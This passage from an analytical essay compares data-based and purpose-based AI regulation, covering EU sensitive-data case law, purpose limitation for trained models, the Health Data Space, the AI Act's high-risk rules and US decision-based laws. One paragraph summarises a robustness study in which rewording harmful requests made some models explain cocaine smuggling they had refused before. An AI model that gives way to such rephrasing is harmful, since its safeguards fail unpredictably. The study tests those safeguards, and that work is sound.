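In October 2024, the Court went further in Case C-21/23. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued him for handling customers' health data without their explicit consent. The Court held that an order is health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. So a pharmacy that takes an online order for hay fever tablets needs explicit consent or another of Article 9's exceptions. The Court's Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges decide, had thought the orders too uncertain a guide to anyone's health. For example, some of the medicines needed no prescription, and a customer might have been buying them for her mother.

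These rulings confirm that European law takes inferences into account when classifying data as sensitive, as Solove assumes, but they do not establish his conclusion that the sensitive category covers nearly everything. Each case involved one short deduction that any reader could make. Neither settles whether a thousand posts about football and cooking become health data because a model can predict from them, with 80% accuracy, that their author is depressed. If the Court applied the pharmacy test to such a prediction, a company would have to treat almost any long record of a person's behaviour as sensitive.

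A draft of the European Commission's amendments that leaked in November 2025 would have confined Article 9 to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, which would have undone much of both rulings. The Commission dropped this change before it published the proposal later that month. It instead proposed a new exception for sensitive data that remains in the material used to develop or operate an AI system. Under this exception, a developer must try not to collect such data and must remove any it finds. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer must keep the data from influencing the system's outputs or reaching other people.

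The member states' October position includes a version of this exception, but both rulings stand until it becomes law.

The proposed exception reflects part of Solove's case, that developers cannot fully separate sensitive data from the enormous collections of text they use to train models. But its purpose, "AI", is strangely broad for a purpose-based rule, because it covers both a model that looks for tumours and a model that ranks job applicants. Someone who followed Solove would treat those two very differently, based on what each model was going to decide.

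### Sorting applications instead of certifying models

If the data reveals little about how dangerous a system is, testing the model won't reveal much more, according to Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Lawmakers often hope to use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, as they use crash tests for cars. A car that protects its driver at 100 km/h should also protect him at 60, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so good results on one set of questions don't guarantee good results on the next.

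To demonstrate this, the researchers took 160 dangerous requests from a safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only details such as punctuation, capitalization and the wording of the surrounding instructions. They gave every version to 11 models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5% across versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20%. Some models refused to explain how to smuggle cocaine when asked one way but explained it when asked another.

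The models were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may be very different in current systems. The test also measured whether models refuse criminal requests, not whether they read X-rays correctly. The argument about crash tests does not depend on the numbers, though, because a regulator who approves a model for every use based on a test score is assuming that the test resembles every use.

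Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators sort application domains into two tiers. The high-risk tier might include medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and legal decisions. A human would have to stay involved in these, and auditors would check the system's outputs in use. The low-risk tier, which might include summaries, image generation and content recommendations, would need only warnings and disclaimers. Regulators could run this scheme without understanding how any model works internally, and they wouldn't have to start again each time a company released a new one.

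The difficulty is that some of these domains are fields of work and others are tasks. A summary of the discharge letter would fall in the low-risk tier, but a doctor may rely on it to make a diagnosis, and a disclaimer will not help the patient much if the summary is wrong. Regulators would do better to ask what decision the output informs, so that they could treat a summary for a doctor differently from a summary of a film. Human involvement does not guarantee safety either, and the researchers warn that a bored expert may approve whatever the system suggests.

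### Defining harm and paying for the assessment

A common objection to Solove is that harm is much harder to define in advance than a category of data. A hospital can teach a new secretary what a patient record is in a morning, but teaching her what counts as harm would be harder because people disagree about it even when they agree on the facts. For example, a bank that refuses a loan hurts the applicant, but it may also save her from a debt she could never repay. PCAST listed possible harms as an illustration but avoided this problem by saying that deciding which were serious enough to regulate was outside its task.

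Solove replies that the categories aren't clear either, and that many of their borders are too blurry to be useful. The pharmacy case is good evidence for this, since the Advocate General and the judges disagreed about whether an order for a packet of tablets was health data, and a shopkeeper is unlikely to judge better than they did. But any rule looks bad if it is judged only by its hard cases. Most hospital files are obviously medical, and a secretary can follow HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers without a theory of privacy.

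A better answer is that a purpose-based limit need not mention harm. When a state forbids insurers to let AI deny a claim without a doctor's review, the legislators have already decided that wrongful denials are harmful, and the insurer only has to know whether it is denying a claim. The EU's AI Act similarly lists high-risk uses. This makes purpose-based limits nearly as easy to apply as data-based ones in simple cases, but Solove's own complaint about arbitrary lists then applies to them too. Several states restrict the use of AI to deny claims but allow it to flag claims that somebody should deny, and it is hard to find a theory of harm that draws the line exactly there.

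The other objection is that a large insurer can afford lawyers and statisticians to write a risk assessment for every system it uses, and a clinic with two doctors can't. A large company may also be good at writing assessments that find little risk, and a regulator with a small staff will read few of them closely. By contrast, the clinic can easily understand a flat ban on putting patient records into unapproved tools.

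Proportionality, the central principle of Solove's proposal, answers part of this objection. If duties rise with risk, a clinic that uses AI to check its spelling has very few duties compared with an insurer that automates thousands of denials. The present system also costs small organisations money, since the personnel manager with the sick notes needs legal advice to find out whether one of Article 9's exceptions applies. Somebody still has to assess the risk before anyone can set proportionate duties. A regulator could do this once for each common use and publish the results, so that the clinic could look up "appointment reminders" or "summaries for a doctor" and follow the instructions. The clinic would have to pay for its own assessment only if its use was unusual.

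## The case for tying purpose to the data and to models trained on it

When a state bars insurers from using software to deny claims, it regulates the insurer, wherever the software came from. Supporters of a third position want whoever collects data to set its permitted purposes when they collect it. Those purposes would then bind everyone who later uses the data or anything built from it, including AI models.

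Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, a philosopher and a legal scholar in Germany, explain the idea with an imaginary psychiatric study. A research group at a public university hospital wants to diagnose mental illness from the sound of people's voices. Patients volunteer their recordings and medical records because they hope to improve treatment, and the group trains a model that can detect depression. It then passes the model to an insurer, which runs it on calls to a hotline. In their other version, the model goes to a company that builds software for evaluating job interviews. An applicant who has never been to the hospital may then miss out on a job because her voice resembles those of its patients.

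heise online's *AI models*, an interview with the two scholars, mentions a company that already offers employers a similar product, software for recognising depressed applicants by their voices. The offer shows that the company expects employers to pay, but it doesn't show that the software works or that anyone built it from patients' data.

### The compatibility test in European law

The nearest thing to this position in current law is the GDPR's restriction on repurposing personal data, the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b). Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*, put its exceptions in order. An organisation first asks whether the new purpose is research, statistics or archiving in the public interest, and then whether the person has consented or a specific law permits the reuse. If none of these applies, it must use the compatibility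 test in Article 6(4), which has five factors. Suppose that the hospital still holds the recordings under the patients' names and wants to use them to train a tool for job interviews:

- The first factor is the link between the two purposes. Psychiatric research and hiring have almost nothing to do with each other.
- The second is the context in which the hospital collected the data, especially its relationship with the patients. People who volunteer for a hospital's research don't expect to be helping a recruiter.
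- The third is the nature of the data. Health data is one of Article 9's special categories, so this factor weighs heavily against the hospital.
- The fourth is the possible consequences for the people in the data. These could be small, since few of the patients will ever apply for a job with an employer that uses the tool.
- The fifth is the existence of safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes. The hospital could easily provide these, and they would count in its favour.

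The hospital should fail this test. But the fourth factor has a serious weakness, because it concerns the people whose data the hospital reuses, while the tool mainly harms other people.

Commercial cases are often harder to decide. In *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz (2026) consider a shop that collects customers' addresses to deliver goods and later uses them to train a system that recommends products. They regard this as a new purpose, even though the addresses haven't changed, and argue that preparing the data, training the model and using it may each involve a separate change of purpose. The shop has a better argument for reusing the data than the hospital does, because its customers may expect recommendations and a bad recommendation does them little harm.

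Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the existing principle "rather toothless" because the organisation that wants to reuse the data applies the test itself, the factors are vague, and consent makes the test unnecessary. Selling the data weakens the principle further because, on their reading of the law, the buyer can rely on its own legal basis without being restricted by the original purpose.

### Contextual integrity

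The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity can explain what is wrong with the interview tool without relying on anyone's declared purpose. In *Privacy in Context* (2009), she argues that people object to information moving in ways that break the norms of the setting it came from, not to its moving at all. A flow of information is proper if five things fit those norms: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the conditions on which the sender passes it on.

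In a job interview, the applicant is both the sender and the subject, and the recruiter is the recipient. The expected type of information is her experience and skills, and the usual condition is that the recruiter uses it to fill the job. The depression detector changes the type of information, because the applicant thinks she is describing her last job but the recruiter also receives a guess about her mental health. If a psychiatrist drew the same conclusion from the same voice, the flow would be proper, because patients go to psychiatrists to have their mental health assessed.

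Nissenbaum's approach accounts for inference better than a list of sensitive data does, since a detector may infer depression from a recorded interview in which nobody mentions health. But norms change, and if every large employer used such detectors for ten years, applicants would come to expect them. Nissenbaum answers that a new practice must also serve the aims and values of its setting. Hiring is supposed to find someone who can do the work, and rejecting everybody who sounds depressed serves that aim badly. People may still disagree about particular jobs, and an airline hiring pilots would probably claim an exception.

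The legal scholar Isabel Hahn has suggested using contextual integrity to enforce purpose limitation more strictly against companies that hold a great deal of data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that this does not help with a trained model, because the model may contain no information about any particular person. When the hospital sells its detector, it transfers none of the patients' information. Contextual integrity therefore provides grounds for objecting to what happens in the interview, but much weaker grounds for objecting to the sale that made it possible.

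### How anonymisation removes the purpose

Data protection law has a similar gap. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier divide the life of a model into three steps:

1. Researchers collect data and train the model. The GDPR applies if the data is about identifiable people.
2. Somebody stores, copies or sells the trained model, which consists of a large set of numbers. If nobody can recover personal data from those numbers, the GDPR does not apply.
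3. Somebody runs the model on a person. The GDPR applies again, but now it protects that person's data, and the purpose for which the patients gave their recordings no longer counts.

The patients have rights in the first step but may never feel the effects of the third, which fall on the applicant, who had no say over the first. She has rights in the third step, but she can hardly refuse consent if the employer rejects everyone who does, and she may not even find out that the detector was used. The employer could build it into a larger model whose only output is whether to invite her to an interview, so that no record mentions depression.

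This gap exists only if the model is really anonymous. Models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that each model needs its own assessment. Developers can reduce the risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's data has much influence on the model.

The hospital could also share the anonymised data and let the insurer train its own model. This is more plausible for tables of medical results than in the voice example, because a voice can identify its speaker and is therefore hard to anonymise. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite a 2023 report in *The Observer* that UK Biobank, which holds health data from volunteers, had shared data with insurance companies. But this alone does not show that the insurers used the data to score applicants.

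The AI Act does not prevent this transfer either. It classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires its developers to document why any personal data in the training set was originally collected, but the new purpose does not have to match the original one. A developer could meet this requirement by stating truthfully that the recordings came from a study of psychiatric treatment.

### Purpose limitation for models

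Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would close the gap with two rules. Under the first, people may train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which someone collected its training data. Under the second, nobody may train a model on a dataset without proving what those purposes were and keeping to them. Both rules would apply to anonymous data. The duties they propose fall on several parties:

| Who | Duty |
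|---|---|
| Anyone who trains or reuses a model | Trace the training data to its original purpose and keep to it. Assess in advance what others could do with the model, including uses that the developer does not intend. |
| The model's creator | State the model's purpose before training it. |
| A developer whose assessment finds a possible high-risk use | Register the model with a central authority, which lists it in a public database. |
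| A developer who wants to publish such a model for anyone to download | Wait for the authority's permission, and publish the risk assessment with the model. |
| A creator whom the authority allows only to host the model | Give access only to users and settings that fit the purpose. |
| Anyone who later uses, changes or republishes the model | Keep to the stated purpose. |
| The authority, perhaps the European Commission's AI Office | Decide on open publication, and check that later uses match the registered purpose. |

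The duty to register depends on what the model could do, unlike the AI Act's high-risk duties, which depend largely on what the provider intends. Screening job applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital would have to register its detector even if it had never thought of selling the model to a recruiter. The authority could then bar the hospital from publishing the model and require it to offer access over the internet instead.

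Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that the law should not wait until somebody misuses a model, even if it is only stored on a hospital's server. They consider possessing the model a form of power, since its owner can use it on anyone whose voice they can record. They compare their approach to environmental law, which restricts dangerous activities before anybody falls ill. Their more practical argument is that misuse is hard to prove once the detector is hidden in a larger system. It is easier to supervise one hospital than every employer that might buy a hiring tool, and a public hospital has a reputation to lose. Supervising the hospital helps less if the model has already passed through several companies, because the last buyer can plead ignorance or lie.

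In the heise online interview, Ruschemeier adds that models are easier to regulate than datasets because they need infrastructure and cannot suddenly appear all over the world. This is reasonable for the largest models. But a voice classifier may be small enough to run on a laptop, and anyone with access could then copy it in minutes.

### The European Health Data Space

The EU has already adopted a law that ties the use of health data to specific purposes. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation covers "secondary use" of health records, which means using them for something other than the patient's own care. It permits purposes including public health, official statistics, teaching and health research. These also include training and testing AI, according to A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*. The regulation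 also prohibits some purposes, including advertising and decisions about employment, insurance and loan conditions, according to Cuatrecasas' *European Health Data Space Regulation*.

If the hospital's research group wanted records from other hospitals, it would apply to a national health data access body. Under the text published by EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the body must check that the group's purpose is on the list, that the purpose requires the data, and that the researchers are qualified. If anonymous data would not be enough, the group may request records with codes in place of patients' names, but it must justify the request. The body normally has three months to decide and can take three more for a difficult application.

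The group would then receive a permit that describes the purpose and names the people who may see the data. The permit lasts for up to ten years, and the body can extend it once for up to ten more. The researchers work with the records in a secure computing environment that logs what they do, and they do not receive a copy. The environment's operators must delete the data within six months of the permit's expiry.

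Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but permits the body has already issued still cover their data. A member state may also let public health bodies, and others carrying out public health tasks, use opted-out patients' records for purposes such as research of important public interest. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object more fundamentally to relying on individual choice, because each patient's decision affects people who had no part in it. A detector trained on 10,000 other patients can be used just as easily on a woman who opted out.

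Researchers may also download results from the secure environment after the access body checks that they contain no personal data. That review does not cover where the results will go next. The permit holder must still respect the prohibited purposes, but Ruschemeier told heise online that it is unclear how anyone will control anonymised data once the holder passes it to a third party, because passing it on is not in itself an unauthorised use. A model that detects depression might be downloaded and passed on in the same way if it contains no personal data. Purpose limitation for models is meant to close this gap.

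Nobody can yet judge how well the permits work, because secondary use under the regulation has not begun. According to the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)*, it starts in March 2029 for most kinds of data, including electronic health records, and in March 2031 for the rest, such as genomic data. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, and the Commission has until March 2027 to adopt several of the detailed rules. Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026) reports that on 1 September the Commission published draft technical rules for the network that will connect the national bodies, with comments due by 29 September.

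### Broad purposes, general models and lost discoveries

A developer can get around any of these rules if it is allowed to choose a broad enough purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves give "medical care" as an example of a purpose. A clinic could claim that purpose whether it used the detector to find patients who need help or to turn away patients who seemed likely to miss appointments. Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" is a specific enough purpose under the GDPR, because people must be able to foresee how an organisation will process their data. Ruschemeier also calls the permitted purposes of the EHDS very broad.

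The two scholars reply that a democratically accountable body should set the purposes, not the company that profits from them. They prefer the detailed EHDS lists to the vague factors of Article 6(4). But they leave for later work both their own list and the question of whether a new purpose must be the same as the old one or only compatible with it. Until they settle both, it is hard to know how much their rule would forbid.

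The EHDS's prohibitions are more precise than its permissions, since it is easier to recognise a decision about a job than to define health research. But a prohibition on such decisions is an ordinary purpose-based limit, which a legislature could apply to every hiring tool, whatever data its developer used. Tying the purpose to the data adds an earlier control, because the hospital would have to refuse to sell the data. It also covers harmful uses that no legislature has thought to prohibit.

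The rule that a model must keep to the purposes of its training data is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Developers train these models on text from much of the internet, which millions of people wrote for reasons unrelated to AI. If applied strictly, the rule would leave such a model with almost no lawful use. Roemmich describes a "regulatory paradox", in which laws that assume stable settings and limited purposes have to govern systems built to work across all settings and purposes.

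Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier think that purpose limitation should apply to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and they accept that this rules out models without a fixed purpose. A democratic process would list the permitted purposes, users and settings. This is consistent, but it is a much bigger change than stopping a hospital from selling a depression detector. A short list would prohibit much of what people now do with chatbots, while a long one would bring back the problem of broad purposes. Neither would solve the problem of the training data, since approving a use doesn't change why somebody wrote a blog post in 2012. Their case is therefore much stronger for models that make one kind of prediction from data that people gave for a known reason.

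The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt raised a different objection in 2013. Large datasets are valuable because they reveal patterns that nobody expected, so demanding a list of uses before anyone has examined the data makes little sense. Suppose a neurologist discovers that the hospital's detector also picks up early signs of Parkinson's disease. If its registered purpose is psychiatric treatment, a strict rule would stop her from using it to detect Parkinson's, although most of the volunteers would probably be delighted if she did.

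Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would count basic research as a valid purpose, so the neurologist could study the model freely. She would need a new review only before using it on patients outside the research. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, has published a similar argument that purpose limitation does not obstruct innovation, because organisations have enough room to adapt it to their own projects and risks. The burden depends on how long the review takes. If it took as long as an EHDS permit, the neurologist would wait three to six months, which is tolerable for a hospital but could be serious for a small company with one product.

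The limit could also make more data available. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that fewer people will volunteer for research if they learn that the results may end up with an insurer or employer. They don't measure how many would stay away, which matters because a hospital that loses a few volunteers can still train its detector, but if most refuse, there will be nothing for the neurologist to reuse.

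## Defining the purpose of a model that can do many things

A legislature can avoid tracing training data to its source by listing the dangerous uses of AI and regulating any system meant for one of them. The EU's AI Act mostly takes this approach. Somebody then has to decide what each system is for, which is easy for software that reads mammograms and hard for a chatbot. Suppose a recruiter who has never heard of the AI Act pastes ten applicants' CVs for one job into an ordinary chatbot and asks it to rank them. The provider sells the chatbot for writing, research and any other use a customer might have.

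### Purpose as the provider describes it

Article 3(12) of the Act leaves the provider to state a system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider must assess this purpose before putting the system on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Fry explains in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) that the provider of a high-risk system must also estimate the risks of such misuse.

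An inspector can therefore learn a lot about a system's legal purpose from the provider's brochure. This makes inspection easier, but it also gives the provider considerable control over how the law classifies its product. To catch undeclared uses, such as directing police patrols with a house-price algorithm, Graeden and colleagues would judge whether someone had broken the law by the impact on people, regardless of the data and tools involved. That test would cover the patrols, but probably only after they had begun.

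### Banned uses

Article 5 bans some practices outright. Fry points out that it does not name forbidden technologies but sorts them by what they do. The original list includes:

- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm;
- social scoring;
- predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime;
- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras;
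- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- inferring sensitive facts, such as race or political opinion, from biometric data;
- identifying people by their biometric data in public in real time for law enforcement, with a few exceptions.

Several of these bans depend on the data as well as the purpose. The European Commission counts facial expressions and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of a typed text. So an employer could break the ban on inferring emotions by using software to judge from a video interview whether an applicant was nervous, but probably not by asking a chatbot whether the applicant's cover letter sounded enthusiastic.

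The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban that deals more directly with systems that can do many things. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to produce such images, or by selling a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them without taking reasonable measures to prevent this. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose, so an advertising agency may use a badly protected generator to make pictures of shoes.

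This is a sensible way to divide responsibility for a general-purpose product, because the provider can't avoid responsibility by saying that its generator was meant for advertising. It is harder to apply to hiring. A provider can train software to recognise a nude picture, though not to tell whether the person in it consented. But a ranked list of ten people looks much the same whether a recruiter wants it for a real vacancy or a teacher wants it for a lesson on writing CVs.

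### High-risk uses

Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, when EU product laws require an outside body to assess that product. Many medical devices qualify this way. The second covers uses listed in Annex III under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each heading count. The employment entry covers recruitment and selection, including targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, as well as decisions about promotion and dismissal. The essential services entry includes credit scoring.

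The list is exhaustive, although the European Commission can amend it and must review it every year. Fry argues that lawmakers cannot rank risks neutrally, because nobody can calculate how likely or damaging some AI harms are, and any ranking reflects a view about whose interests matter most. This is a fair criticism of how lawmakers choose the entries, but it matters less to recruiters, who can check the list and see that it includes ranking applicants.

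High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, design for human oversight, put the system through a conformity assessment and register it in an EU database. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so a tool that ranks job candidates is high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule it.

The draft guidelines give an example of how a system's classification depends on its purpose. A system that compares CVs with vacancies and ranks the candidates for an employer is high-risk, but one that makes the same comparison for a job seeker, and shows only her which vacancies suit her best, falls outside the employment entry. The two systems could use the same model and the same CV, but they differ in who controls the result and what they do with it.

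### Small tasks and profiling

Without an exemption, Annex III would cover the software that files job applications in alphabetical order. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider exempt a system that falls under one of the listed uses if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for qualifies, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding does not.
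- It improves the result of work that a human has finished, for example by making a text clearer without changing its conclusion.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's marking, and is not meant to replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment. Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim qualifies, but recommending what to do about the claim does not.

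The European Commission would exempt tools that schedule interviews, write job descriptions from a human recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications, or organise CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The exemption would not apply if the software chose the qualifications for a job description itself, because that choice may decide who gets the job.

The Commission would also assess several components as a single system if together they influence a decision about a person, so providers couldn't avoid the rules by dividing a ranking system into harmless parts. The same would apply to AI agents that pass work to each other.

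A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their work performance, health or reliability. Software that audits past hiring decisions using anonymised records can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters who made those decisions. The exemption therefore depends on the kind of data a system processes as well as on its purpose.

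The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption, documents its reasons and registers the exempted system. National authorities can check the decision later and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties. They are most likely to find such errors in products with a clear purpose, because nobody can list in advance every small task and act of profiling that a chatbot will perform.

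### When somebody changes the purpose

Article 25 deals with systems whose purpose changes after sale. A deployer, distributor or other third party can take on a provider's duties in three ways: by putting its own name on a high-risk system, by substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards, or by changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third explicitly includes general-purpose systems.

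This rule addresses part of Graeden and colleagues' concern about undeclared uses. If a company buys a house-price tool and turns it into a system for deciding who receives public housing, it cannot defend itself by citing the purpose in the original brochure. The rule works well when the buyer is a software firm that builds a new product, but less well when the only change is a sentence typed by a recruiter, because the next sentence may ask for something unrelated, such as a lunch recommendation.

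### A product sold for everything

The high-risk rules apply to AI systems, and a chatbot is a system built on a general-purpose model. The Act has separate rules for the models themselves. Lawyers had already disagreed about whether a general-purpose system has an intended purpose, or whether its provider accepts responsibility only for the high-risk uses that its policy mentions.

The European Commission's draft takes a stricter view than either. If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Such a system may therefore count as a hiring tool even if the provider never mentions hiring. Exclusions must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, so an exclusion in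 the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use.

DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and thinks the standard may be demanding. Many providers advertise their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Under the draft, a provider that markets its product for recruitment but forbids hiring decisions in its terms would have trouble avoiding the high-risk classification.

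The draft also blurs the Act's distinction between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Article 3 places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose, but for a broadly marketed system the Commission would treat foreseeability as a reason to count a use as part of the intended purpose. This is hard to avoid if the Act is to cover chatbots, since a provider could otherwise keep any product out of the high-risk category by describing it vaguely.

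Providers of a chatbot that can rank CVs face an awkward choice under the Act. They can accept the high-risk classification and meet demanding requirements for a product that people mostly use for harmless things. They can remove every reference to hiring from their materials, which may avoid the classification even though the chatbot ranks CVs as well as before. Or they can exclude hiring from the chatbot's uses and sell a separate recruitment product with its own documentation and assessment. The same model would then have different legal purposes in the two products, which is probably the best result the Act can produce, provided that recruiters buy the recruitment product.

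These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### The delay and the military exclusion

Most of this does not yet affect the recruiter. The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council gave practical reasons, mainly that the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would assess systems. Under the Act, systems already on the market become subject to the duties only once their design changes significantly,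 although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Despite the delay, the bans in Article 5 apply, and the law firm COBALT notes that the transparency duties in Article 50, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, have applied since 2 August 2026.

The Act excludes military uses, and it defines the exclusion by purpose. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems "where and in so far" as people sell or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. The Act therefore covers a program that counts vehicles in satellite images when an insurer uses it to study traffic, but not when an army uses it only to find targets. An army could not easily rely on the exclusion if it used a chatbot to choose among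 civilian applicants for a job in its accounts office. A purpose-based limit can in principle cover the choice of a military target, but the Act, the best-known law of this kind, deliberately leaves it out.

### American rules based on the decision

American rules tend to cover types of decisions rather than types of products, which avoids some of the argument about what a chatbot is for. But they must define how much the AI has to contribute to a decision before they apply.

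Colorado first tried something closer to the European model. Its 2024 AI act regulated "high-risk" systems and required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, explains that it drops the duty of care and the required risk programmes and impact assessments, and relies mainly on telling people what has happened to them.

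The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers consequential decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies when an automated tool "materially influences" such a decision, which means that the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The attorney general may adopt rules that clarify this test.

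The law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review, and it lists spell-checking among the exempt technologies. It also has exceptions based on who makes the decision. Health care organisations covered by HIPAA are exempt from most of the law unless the decision is about employment. A hospital that uses AI to hire a nurse therefore has more duties under this law than one that uses AI to decide on a patient's treatment.

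California's privacy agency finalised regulations on automated decision-making in 2025, and businesses that already use such tools for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business relies on the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The state's Civil Rights Council uses a much wider test in its employment regulations, which have applied since October 2025. They cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a human to make one.

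The federal government's policy applies only to its own agencies. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, the White House budget office defined AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for such uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The memorandum presumes that screening applicants for federal jobs is high-impact.

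### Ten CVs

The recruiter asks the chatbot to rank the ten applicants. She might then interview the top three without opening the other CVs, or read all ten carefully and treat the ranking as a second opinion. The table assumes that each rule applies to her employer and that its duties have taken effect.

| Rule | She relies on the ranking | She reads every CV and also considers the ranking |
|---|---|---|
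| EU AI Act | High-risk if ranking candidates is within the system's intended purpose | The same, because human involvement does not change the purpose |
| Colorado's law | Applies | Applies if the ranking affects the outcome |
| California's privacy regulations | Apply | Do not apply if her review meets all three conditions |
| California's civil rights regulations | Apply | Apply, since the ranking helps her to decide |
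| Federal policy, if she works for an agency | Applies | Applies only if the ranking is still a principal basis for the decision |

California's privacy test gives employers a good reason to read the CVs. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a recruiter read them carefully or scrolled through them for ten minutes, and a tired recruiter may believe that she reached the chatbot's conclusion independently. The EU's test avoids this problem because it does not depend on how she decides, but it puts the same duties on a company whose recruiters hardly need the tool.

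Under the AI Act, the duties depend on what the chatbot's provider has said about hiring. If the provider has advertised a general assistant and never clearly excluded recruitment, the chatbot is high-risk on the Commission's reading, and the provider must carry out the conformity assessment and meet the other duties described above. The employer is only a deployer, so it must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system.

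If the provider has consistently excluded hiring in all its materials, an employer that uses the system for hiring may have changed its purpose under Article 25 and legally become its provider. The employer, rather than the original provider, would then have to assess a model it did not build, trained on data it has never seen. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, but not if that provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

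An employer in this position would argue that typing a request does not modify a system's intended purpose. If that argument succeeds, nobody has the high-risk duties for the ranking, because the provider has excluded the use and the employer hasn't become a provider. If it fails, a small firm could take on the duties of a software company just by typing a request. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, and this is one of the most important questions for it to settle there. Data protection and discrimination law already apply to the employer either way.

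Colorado's law puts most of the duties on the employer. The employer must tell applicants in advance that it uses such a tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must describe in plain language what part the tool played and explain how to ask for more, including the tool's name and the types and sources of personal data it used. A rejected applicant can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer may not default to the tool's output. The employer must keep records for at least three years. Applicants cannot sue under this law, and the attorney general must usually give the employer 60 days to correct a violation before going to court.

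The chatbot's provider must give the employer documentation only if it marketed, configured or contracted the tool for such decisions. The law excludes a chatbot entirely if nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits that use. The provider's policy should not exempt the employer's own ranking, because the recruiter plainly intends to use the chatbot for a hiring decision. The employer also remains liable for discrimination when it uses a tool in a way the developer did not intend. Colorado thus avoids much of the European problem, since the employer has duties it can perform, such as sending a letter, and doesn't have to certify somebody else's model.

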